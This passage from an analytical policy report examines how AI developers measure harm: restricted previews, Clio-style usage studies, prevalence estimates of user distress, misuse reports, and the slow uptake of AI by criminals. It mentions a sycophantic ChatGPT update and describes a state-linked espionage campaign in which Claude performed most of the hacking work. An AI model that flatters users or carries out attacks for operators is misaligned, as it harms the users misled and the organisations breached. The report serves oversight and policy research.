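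OpenAI published a system card, its report on a model's safety testing, at the start of the preview and a fuller one on 9 July. The table of contents of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists no section on the preview. It does list a study that was closer to an experiment and needed no early users. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's rules, and the company compared their rate with the rate in a similar simulation of GPT-5.5.

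In the study, OpenAI predicted that the overall rate of violations would stay about the same. Forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for their number, so either change could be due to chance. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

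This study had a comparison group and could detect events that happen a few times in 100,000 replies, which are too rare for 20 partners to catch reliably by reporting problems to their account representatives. But it replaced only the final reply, so it could not show how a person would answer the new model or what they would do afterwards. OpenAI also did all the analysis itself.

### Were the releases built to produce evidence?

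The table sets the two releases beside a late-stage drug trial.

| | Phase 3 drug trial | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes named in advance | Specific and measurable | Broad: lessons learned, flaws fixed | Broad: misuse stopped, normal work possible |
| Comparison group | Patients on placebo or another treatment | None, though some partners compared models | None announced |
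| Stopping rule | Usual in large trials | None announced | None announced |
| Analysis by someone without a stake | Independent board and regulator | Security firms checked a sample of flaws | Government testers, who published no results |

Both releases look more like ways to reduce exposure than ways to produce evidence. Reducing exposure was the stated purpose of the government's request regarding GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the norm. Mythos Preview produced more evidence, including the discovery that repairs were the bottleneck, but that evidence was mainly about the state of the world's software and had little bearing on whether the public could safely use a model like Fable 5.

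Restricting a dangerous model to a small group is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it, because it gives defenders time. How much time they gained is less clear. In late May, maintainers had yet to patch most of the reported open-source flaws, and Fable 5 came out less than three weeks later. At that point, the public's protection depended heavily on Anthropic's filters.

Anthropic could have learned more with little extra effort. When it added 150 organisations in June, it could have drawn lots among candidates that were about equally critical to decide who joined first. A few months later, it could have compared how quickly the organisations with access and those still waiting fixed their flaws, and how often attackers broke into each group's systems. Anthropic was already rationing access, so some candidates had to wait anyway, which weakens the objection that it would be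 wrong to leave a hospital or a water company waiting because of a lottery.

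## Usage records and the companies that hold them

A developer can learn far more from a general release than from a preview with a few partners. Hundreds of millions of people may use the model, and the company's servers record their requests and the model's responses. These records are called usage data, and a handful of companies hold most of them. Regulators usually see only a percentage in a published report, and that percentage depends on many choices the company made in analyzing the conversations.

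### From a conversation to a statistic

How long an AI company keeps users' conversations depends on the product and the user's settings. Field, in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, reports that Anthropic extended the period to five years for people who do not opt out of training. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a case in which a company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, but the scores from its safety software for seven. Once the conversations are deleted, a researcher could still count the flags but not check whether they were right.

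Anthropic built a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without staff having to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A small language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the person wanted help with, leaving out personal details. Other software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. Finally, a model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.

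By then, the conversation from Osaka is one of many in a group with a title such as "Research and develop solutions for aging populations and elderly care". Clio did find such a group, and elder care came up more often in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others.

An example run of Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic tested it on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% in the right topic category. But because Clio discards small groups, it will miss rare events. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic's safety staff therefore use a version without the minimum group sizes when they look for abusive accounts.

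The last step is the company's decision whether to publish its usage figures. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a commercial reason not to, because competitors can learn about a company's customers from these figures.

### What people do with AI

For the first Clio study, Anthropic analysed one million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude. Coding was the most prominent use, and building web and mobile applications alone made up over 10% of conversations.

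A study of ChatGPT the following year, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), gave a very different picture. It also used language models to label conversations, and nobody on the team read any messages. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* summarises the results. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for only 4.2% of messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but this seems to be a count of messages. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the researchers drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations.

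Both studies may be right, because Claude and ChatGPT attract different people. But a regulator who read only the first would have overestimated how much of the public's AI use is programming.

Reporting the shares with decimals also overstates how certain the labels are. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the ChatGPT study, explains in *I read the AI usage reports so you don’t have to* that researchers have no set of correct labels to check against, so they compare the model's labels with those of human raters. The raters agreed with the model more often than they agreed with one another. This is a good result for the model, but it also means that the categories are vague. If two people cannot agree whether a message asks for guidance or information, the share of each depends partly on who labels the messages.

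Companies now publish such figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the ChatGPT study, and the 26 October edition covers messages up to September 2026. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs* (2026), people use AI in about two thirds of occupations, but for only about a fifth of the work within a given job.

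Anthropic's Economic Index series matches conversations to the US government's list of the tasks that make up each job. Earlier editions relied on samples from a single week. For the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and could see changes from hour to hour. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Although this increase was predictable, it shows that a developer can see a sudden change in use within a day. Detection delay could be very short for harms that appear in large numbers of conversations.

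Anthropic also linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their answers to a survey about work. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than those who worked with it step by step. The survey collected information that conversations with Claude don't show, but its respondents were unusual. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

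### Counting people in distress

These studies measure what people do, which may have little to do with harm. In October 2025 OpenAI published figures that come closer to harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show three kinds of warning sign:

- possible signs of psychosis or mania: 0.07%
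- explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%
- signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15%

TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) calculates that about 1.2 million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, based on 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users. The same calculation gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three figures together would count them more than once.

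OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare, which is true as a percentage, but on a service with 800 million users, even a very rare problem can affect as many people every week as live in a city. The estimates may be enough to justify an easy remedy, such as showing a crisis helpline number.

The estimates do not show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition. As OpenAI points out, mental distress exists in every society, so some users would show these signs whatever the model did. The 0.15% figure is compatible with ChatGPT comforting people who were already suicidal, making them worse, or having no effect on them.

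To tell these apart, researchers would need a comparison group, though a sudden change in the model can provide a rough substitute. Weekly estimates from spring 2025 might have shown whether warning signs became more common while the flattering April update was in use, but OpenAI published only one estimate for each sign, with no earlier figures. A rise would have suggested harm but not proved it, because people might reveal more to a more agreeable chatbot without getting any worse.

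The percentages are also hard to measure. OpenAI says small differences in method can change them significantly. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 0.15% of a million users really do show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
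| Show signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Do not show signs | 999 | 997,501 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,349 | 997,651 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand unaffected users, but only 1,350 of its 2,349 flags, or about 57%, are correct because unaffected users outnumber affected users by more than 600 to one.

A company that simply counted flags would report a rate of 0.23%. It can correct for the classifier's errors only if it knows the error rates very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.15% of unaffected users and the company believes the figure is 0.1%, its corrected estimate will be 0.21%, which is more than a third too high.

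Reviewers can find false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, 150 missed cases are spread among nearly a million users without a flag, so reviewers would have to check the records of about 6,650 people, on average, to find one. The missed cases may also differ from those the classifier catches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. OpenAI did not give its classifier's error rates alongside the October estimates.

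In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its latest model update had cut the rate of undesirable replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. These figures measure the model's behaviour by OpenAI's own definitions and do not show whether users were better off. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the definitions are debatable too.

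### What the records leave out

Business use is probably the largest gap in usage records. The first Clio study left out all business customers. OpenAI excludes company accounts and its coding agent, Codex, from its figures on individual users, though it publishes separate figures on businesses. Some organisations also have agreements that stop the developer from keeping any of their data. If one of them later discovers that its AI system has been treating customers unfairly, the developer has no conversations to review.

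The gap matters more as businesses move from chatbots to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Deming, agents already produce most of the text that OpenAI's models generate for business customers. A study of consumer chats therefore covers a shrinking share of what the models do.

Many people use a model through another company's product. When a homework app sends a child's question to Claude, Anthropic may see the question without knowing that a child asked it or what the app did with the answer. The Economic Index includes some of this traffic, but only requests sent directly to Anthropic, not those sent through another company's cloud service.

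A model that runs on the user's own machine leaves no record with its developer. Anyone can run an open-weight model this way, and people who want to hide what they are doing have a good reason to. If a developer tightens its monitoring and then sees less misuse, some of the misuse may have moved to locally run models, where nobody counts it.

Even complete records from one company would show only part of many people's AI use. Deming notes that company data reveal little about people who switch between models or don't use AI. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses to help may ask Gemini next, and each company then has a record of only its own exchange. If regulators added the companies' figures together, they would count that person twice.

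Usage records also don't show what happens after a chat ends, which Tamkin and colleagues list among Clio's fundamental limits. A developer can see that someone asked for a persuasive letter about an unpaid bill, but not whether the bill was real or whether anyone paid it. If a user who has talked about suicide stops writing, that person may have recovered, come to harm or moved to another chatbot. Usage data can therefore help establish how common a use is, but seldom how severe its consequences are.

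### What follows from the developer's choices

A developer decides which questions to ask of its records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions instead of those outside researchers would ask. OpenAI presented the 2025 ChatGPT study as evidence that the product creates economic value, and said the study supported its belief that access to AI should be a basic right. The figures may be accurate, but none of the findings OpenAI highlighted concerned how often ChatGPT's practical guidance was wrong, or what happened to people who followed it.

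Definitions matter just as much. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of users counts only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while its estimate of 0.05% of messages also counts implicit ones. The same problem can appear as one message in 2,000 or as more than a million people a week. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and tools will change. If next year's percentage is lower, outsiders will not know whether fewer people are in distress or OpenAI has narrowed the definition, unless OpenAI also applies the old definition to the new data.

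Publication takes time even when companies withhold nothing. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) came out in mid-January and described conversations from the previous November, just before the company released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) came out about six weeks after its sample ended, and Google's study took three months. OpenAI's monthly updates are faster.

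These delays are short compared with the time a company can take to decide whether to publish. OpenAI's leaders received troubling emails from users in March 2025, and the company published its estimates in late October, when it also announced that it had improved the model. A company may reasonably want a remedy ready before it announces a problem, but waiting for the repair lengthens the reporting delay, and regulators lose the chance to consider other remedies in the meantime.

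Voluntary publication can also make a company look worse than rivals that publish nothing. OpenAI's estimates led to headlines about a million suicidal users, while a rival that had never counted would have had nothing to report. A regulator who judged companies by their published figures would penalise those that had measured the problem and disclosed it.

### Letting outsiders study the records

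The simplest proposal is for companies to let independent researchers choose the questions. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers. It describes the arrangements in an appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each team wrote its own questions, Clio applied them to about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only groupings and totals. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but could not block unwelcome findings.

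The Stanford group's results show why questions from outside researchers are useful. Earlier research suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes work and keep consequential tasks for themselves. The group found that in over half of conversations, people handed Claude tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. This finding could help a regulator decide which uses to examine first.

The pilot also showed that Claude answers whatever question researchers give it, even when the conversation contains little evidence. If they ask it to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, and it may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Researchers could not read the conversations to catch such errors, so they could only test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chats that contains more casual use than Claude's real traffic. Anthropic removed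 one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. It strongly advises against using these groups to measure how often a harm occurs and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

Anthropic chose three research teams it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and left out business customers. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of usage records in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. This was reasonable for a first trial, but researchers Anthropic does not choose have no right to the same access.

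A more independent arrangement could build on the ChatGPT study, which used a "data clean room" to analyse users' jobs and demographics. An outside firm held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. If that firm answered to a regulator or a public research body, that body could approve the queries, and the AI company could no longer decide alone which ones to allow.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide data to approved researchers who study systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being. A national regulator approves the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A company may ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but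 it must then propose another way to provide the data.

The precedent is encouraging, but the detailed procedure for access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Chatbots would also raise a harder privacy problem than most social media, because people often tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else.

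In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person could extract that person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and automated privacy checks missed major leaks. The attack worked less often when Clio analysed more conversations, and the researchers did not try it on Anthropic's real system.

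Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from its pilot, and they could not identify any user in two weeks. Anthropic considers manipulation by outsiders possible but impractical. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access gives more people both the knowledge and the motive to attempt manipulation. The audit is good evidence that the published data were safe, but weaker evidence that a much larger programme would be.

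Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes a stronger protection, differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. A method designed to hide individual conversations will also hide very rare harms from regulators. Anthropic faces a similar trade-off because it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in response to the Imperial audit.

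The privacy objection is much weaker when regulators want only a count. If 1.2 million people show a warning sign, a company can add or subtract a few hundred at random to protect individuals without changing any policy decision. It could publish such counts every week under a fixed definition, and outsiders would not need to see even a summary of what people had said. The objection is stronger for detailed accounts of a few severe cases, for which researchers may need the consent of the people involved or their families.

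Companies can also object that usage data are trade secrets. This is plausible for the number of business customers or the tasks they pay for, but less so for broad shares of consumer use, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish. A company could give sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence. Anthropic could also share the ways around safeguards that it withheld from its research partners, since a regulator cannot judge how well the safeguards work without seeing them.

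## How developers find and report misuse

Usage studies show what most people do with AI, but they are a poor way to find the few who use it to defraud or spy on others. Developers employ separate teams of investigators to find these users. The public learns what these teams find mainly from misuse reports, in which developers describe harmful users they found and removed.

### From a flag to a published case

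Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of warnings that can start an investigation: automatic detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, security partners, and public information. Investigators then study what the person was doing and identify them if the evidence allows. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and decides whether to tell governments, other firms or the public.

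Investigators often have to link several accounts before they can see the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with social media posts written with ChatGPT. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Asking ChatGPT for a promotional post is normal, but these users wrote in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

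Developers publish few of the misuse cases they find. Anthropic says the cases in its reports are the most notable and novel it has found, and that they "aren't typical misuse". In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, most of which the public will never read about individually.

### How the companies' reports differ

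OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) cover people who misused the companies' own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers attackers' use of AI tools that Google does not make. Microsoft's yearly Digital Defense Report (2026) covers cyberattacks of every kind, with AI as one theme.

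| Company | Reports in 2026 | Cases | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least four: February, June, August, October | 7, 2, 1 and 2 | ChatGPT and API accounts, public web pages |
| Anthropic | One broad report, in September | At least 38 labelled groups | Claude accounts, partners' tips, public information |
| Google | February, May, September, November | Trends, with cases as examples | Gemini accounts, break-ins at other firms, its own research |
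| Microsoft | One yearly report, plus separate studies | AI is one theme among many | Security signals from customers' systems |

The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* had ten cases, and the latest report has two. This drop is very weak evidence that misuse has fallen, because OpenAI now publishes shorter reports on narrower themes.

Anthropic's figure also has to be partly reconstructed. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 labelled groups from the September report but omits at least one, a Russian espionage group. A group may use one account or many, so this number isn't comparable with the 832 banned accounts.

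For its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group drew on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after a break-in. Google can therefore start from a victim and work back to the AI, whichever company made the model, an advantage that a company with only a chatbot lacks.

Microsoft also relies largely on traces attackers leave behind. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack* describes how the company identified probable AI use from traits of the attackers' code, such as emoji used as markers. Microsoft may miss AI use by attackers who delete the emoji.

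Each company sees different evidence of misuse, so their figures can't be added together, but one company's report can corroborate another's. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data from hotel guests. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the Russian espionage group had used the same method, with Claude's help.

Developers can take months to publish cases of misuse. Anthropic's September report includes activity the company had stopped as early as December 2025, about nine months before. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, but outsiders can't tell which cases it shared or when.

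### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies. It had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the spies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct most of the timeline.

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with authorities. It published its account about seven weeks after the investigation, or two months after detection. The next day it corrected its description of Claude's speed in the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

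The group tried to break into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Some authorities heard of the campaign within about ten days of its detection, a short reporting delay. But Anthropic did not name those authorities, and a regulator responsible for AI may have learned of the campaign from the news in November. The time between the campaign's start and its detection is unknown because Anthropic's announcement gives no start date.

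Security researchers quickly complained that they could check very little of this. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* explains that these are the digital traces attackers leave in a system. Defenders use them to find out whether they are victims too. Beaumont also thought the attackers' techniques were ordinary and that existing tools could already detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

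Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, since at least some defenders could act on the information. Klein's reply doesn't address the criticism from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, who credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

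Easterly was asking how much of the harm, if any, AI had caused. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. He also said that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and people did that. Anthropic's records hold the best evidence on Easterly's question, and a regulator could examine them in confidence without publishing anything useful to attackers.

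Later findings make the "marketing stunt" explanation less convincing. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents. Neither finding establishes how much Claude contributed in 2025.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, could not see why Chinese state hackers with access to private models would choose an American service whose owner was likely to catch them. She suspected that they wanted the publicity, though convenience seems at least as likely. Her question applies to every misuse report, because spies who run their own models never appear in Anthropic's records.

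### Who gets caught

A company's misuse report includes only people it caught using a service it monitors for a purpose it looks for. The September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm. One is distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers, which Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping. The seven areas don't include intimate images made without consent, which Bengio and colleagues list among the documented harms of AI. Companies that offer image generators are better placed to detect those images.

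Even a reassuring result is hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and pointed to their safeguards against cyberattacks. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but the public could use Fable for only about two months of the period, and criminals may have preferred cheaper models or escaped notice.

Criminals can also hide their misuse by using innocent customers' accounts. One group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests reach automatic detectors from an account with a history of legitimate use.

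When a company catches people misusing its models, they may switch to other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned to have some status reports edited. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and they described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that resumed its work on ChatGPT after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier, and also made videos with other companies' tools.

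Criminologists have the same difficulty with recorded crime. Police figures include only crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered, and that the police then recorded. In 2014 inspectors found that police in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Forces improved their recording, and recorded violence rose steeply over the next few years, but the national survey of victims showed no comparable rise. Without the survey, many people would have concluded that the country was becoming much more violent.

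A hypothetical developer shows how little a count of bans reveals on its own.

| | Harmful users | Share using this service | Share of those caught | Accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 80% | 25% | 200 |
| Next year, if misuse grows | 1,500 | 80% | 25% | 300 |
| Next year, if detection improves | 1,000 | 80% | 37.5% | 300 |
| Next year, if users move elsewhere | 1,000 | 40% | 25% | 100 |

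The developer knows only the number of bans, shown in the last column. It could present 300 bans as a sign of a growing threat or of effective detectors. It could also cite 100 bans as proof that its safeguards work, even though half the harmful users had simply left.

Reported misuse can rise because detection improves. California Insider's *Microsoft* reports that Microsoft identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024. Propagandists probably did use AI more, since the tools had improved and become cheaper. But Microsoft may also have become better at recognising AI content, and the count alone can't show how much of the increase came from that. Similarly, Anthropic updated its detectors to catch the most dangerous users after studying the 832 accounts, so its bans for cyber misuse could rise next year even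 if misuse stays the same.

Developers could publish several numbers to help separate these explanations. The simplest is the number of accounts investigators examined. If a company bans 50% more accounts after examining 50% more, it may just have looked harder. Examining a random sample each year under fixed rules would be better still, because the sample would not depend on what the detectors flag. The sample would have to be large. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten, and chance alone could easily produce six one year and fourteen the next.

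The number of false alarms also helps show whether a rise in confirmed cases comes from more misuse or broader detection. Suppose investigators confirm 200 of 1,000 flags in one year and 300 of 3,000 in the next. The confirmed share has fallen from 20% to 10%, which suggests that the company is flagging activity more readily. If they instead confirm 300 of 1,500 flags in the second year, and the detectors haven't changed, misuse on the service has probably grown.

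Neither number includes misuse that has moved to another service. To learn about that misuse, regulators need reports from victims, who can lose money whichever model the criminal used. Victims' reports can also come before a developer's. In August 2025, the FBI warned the public about scammers who posed as law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. OpenAI's report describing this scam came out in February 2026. Victims seldom know whether a scammer used AI, so their reports are most useful when investigators can match them to a developer's records.

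### What policymakers have learned

Misuse reports have given policymakers good evidence that certain harms exist. In their report for governments, Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' security analyses for the finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Laboratory tests could have shown only that such attacks were possible.

Outsiders can sometimes verify the evidence, especially in propaganda cases, where much of the material is public. Fortune (2026) followed up OpenAI's account of the Burke Institute by contacting an author listed on the institute's website, who hadn't known it was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank, and reporters could test that claim, but nobody could test Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign in the same way.

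The reports also contain some evidence about remedies. OpenAI found that some AI-written propaganda posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the use of AI. In a romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men, paid advertisements on social media appeared to bring in many of the targets. A regulator might therefore achieve more by making social networks check their advertisers than by making ChatGPT refuse more requests. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an operation in which a fake research centre run by Russians had published mostly original work by local staff, which better chatbot safeguards would not have stopped. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the staff apparently did not know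 who they were working for.

The reports give much weaker evidence of how much harm people suffered. OpenAI's evidence on the romance scam came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. The victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet, so banks and payment firms should have records of the losses.

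## How long criminals take to learn to use AI

Losses from a new kind of fraud may not appear in banks' records until years after the release of the technology behind it. Criminals have to discover what a new model is good for, get it to work reliably and find a way to collect the money. Most wait for someone else to do this first. Meanwhile, a developer can truthfully report that it has seen little misuse, as OpenAI did nine months after it announced GPT-2.

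A quiet period like this is weak evidence of safety because it would probably occur whether or not misuse was coming. Suppose a regulator thinks a new tool is equally likely to become a common means of fraud within five years or never to become one. If the first year would be quiet in 90% of cases where the tool later becomes one, and in 99% of cases where it doesn't, a quiet first year raises the probability that it never will from 50% to only 52%.

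### From a trial to a common crime

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, use a model by the security researcher Ross Anderson and colleagues that treats cybercriminals as small technology start-ups. A few skilled people try a new capability, and most of their experiments fail. Someone then has to make it reliable, since a fraud that usually fails wastes labour and attracts attention. Whoever succeeds can often earn more by selling the tool than by using it. Buyers of early hacking tools needed so much help that sellers began to run the tools for them, so less skilled offenders could pay for the service. Offenders still need a way to collect the money without the police tracing it to them. Once they have one, the crime can grow until victims run short, defenders catch up or offenders compete for the same resources.

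Criminals go through the stages of learning to use AI more slowly than legitimate firms. They have no outside investors, share information poorly because they distrust one another, and lose some of their skilled people to arrest.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) give the best dates for the delay at each stage in *All the Pieces Matter!*. They collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, an English-language dark web forum, and sorted the communities by their role in fraud, from technical tools to money laundering. They then searched for mentions of AI. The hacking community made 62% of the mentions, and its monthly rate rose 79-fold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The community that discusses fraud against banks first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after the release, and the money-laundering community first mentioned it in February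 2025, after 27 months.

These dates rest on only three mentions of AI among the bank fraudsters and five among the launderers. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, there would be about a one in seven chance that the first came in the 18th month or later. The launderers' delay is less likely to be due to chance, but all five of their mentions were comments and could have come from a single conversation. Criminals may also use AI without discussing it.

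Even so, 18 months is long compared with a developer's release schedule. At the rate it updated GPT-4o, OpenAI would have made about eight major updates before the bank fraudsters first mentioned AI.

### Why the first year is a poor guide

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found this pattern, the experience curve, in many industries. If each doubling cuts the cost by a share *r*, then

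cost of the *n*th unit = cost of the first × (1 − *r*)^(log₂ *n*).

When very few people use a technique, its cost falls slowly because they gain little experience with it. As more people use it, the cost falls further, which gives others a reason to adopt it.

The adoption of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies the sociologist Everett Rogers's version of this curve to cybercrime. In his scheme, the first 2.5% of eventual users are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters. The majority follow only after people they respect have shown that the innovation works.

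A hypothetical example combines the two curves. Ten of 1,000 fraud groups adopt an AI voice tool in the first year, and the ratio of users to non-users then grows fivefold each year. Each group that has the tool commits ten frauds a year with it. A fraud costs £1,000 to carry out by the end of the first year, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total number of frauds doubles.

| Year | Groups using the tool | Frauds that year | Cost per fraud at year's end |
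|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | £1,000 |
| 2 | 48 | 480 | £570 |
| 3 | 202 | 2,020 | £350 |
| 4 | 558 | 5,580 | £240 |
| 5 | 863 | 8,630 | £190 |

The fifth year has 86 times as many frauds as the first. A regulator who drew a straight line through the first two years would expect about 1,600 frauds in the fifth year, less than 20% of the true number. If an older method costs £300 per fraud, the AI tool becomes cheaper only during the fourth year, which is when the number of users grows fastest.

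Criminals don't publish the costs that would show whether AI crime follows an S-curve, and that shape is much easier to recognise afterwards than to forecast. A tool that is about to fail could also produce 100 frauds in its first year, then 120 in the second and 60 in the third. The rule of three can't tell the two cases apart, because it assumes the chance of harm stays the same over time.

### Ransomware and impersonation fraud

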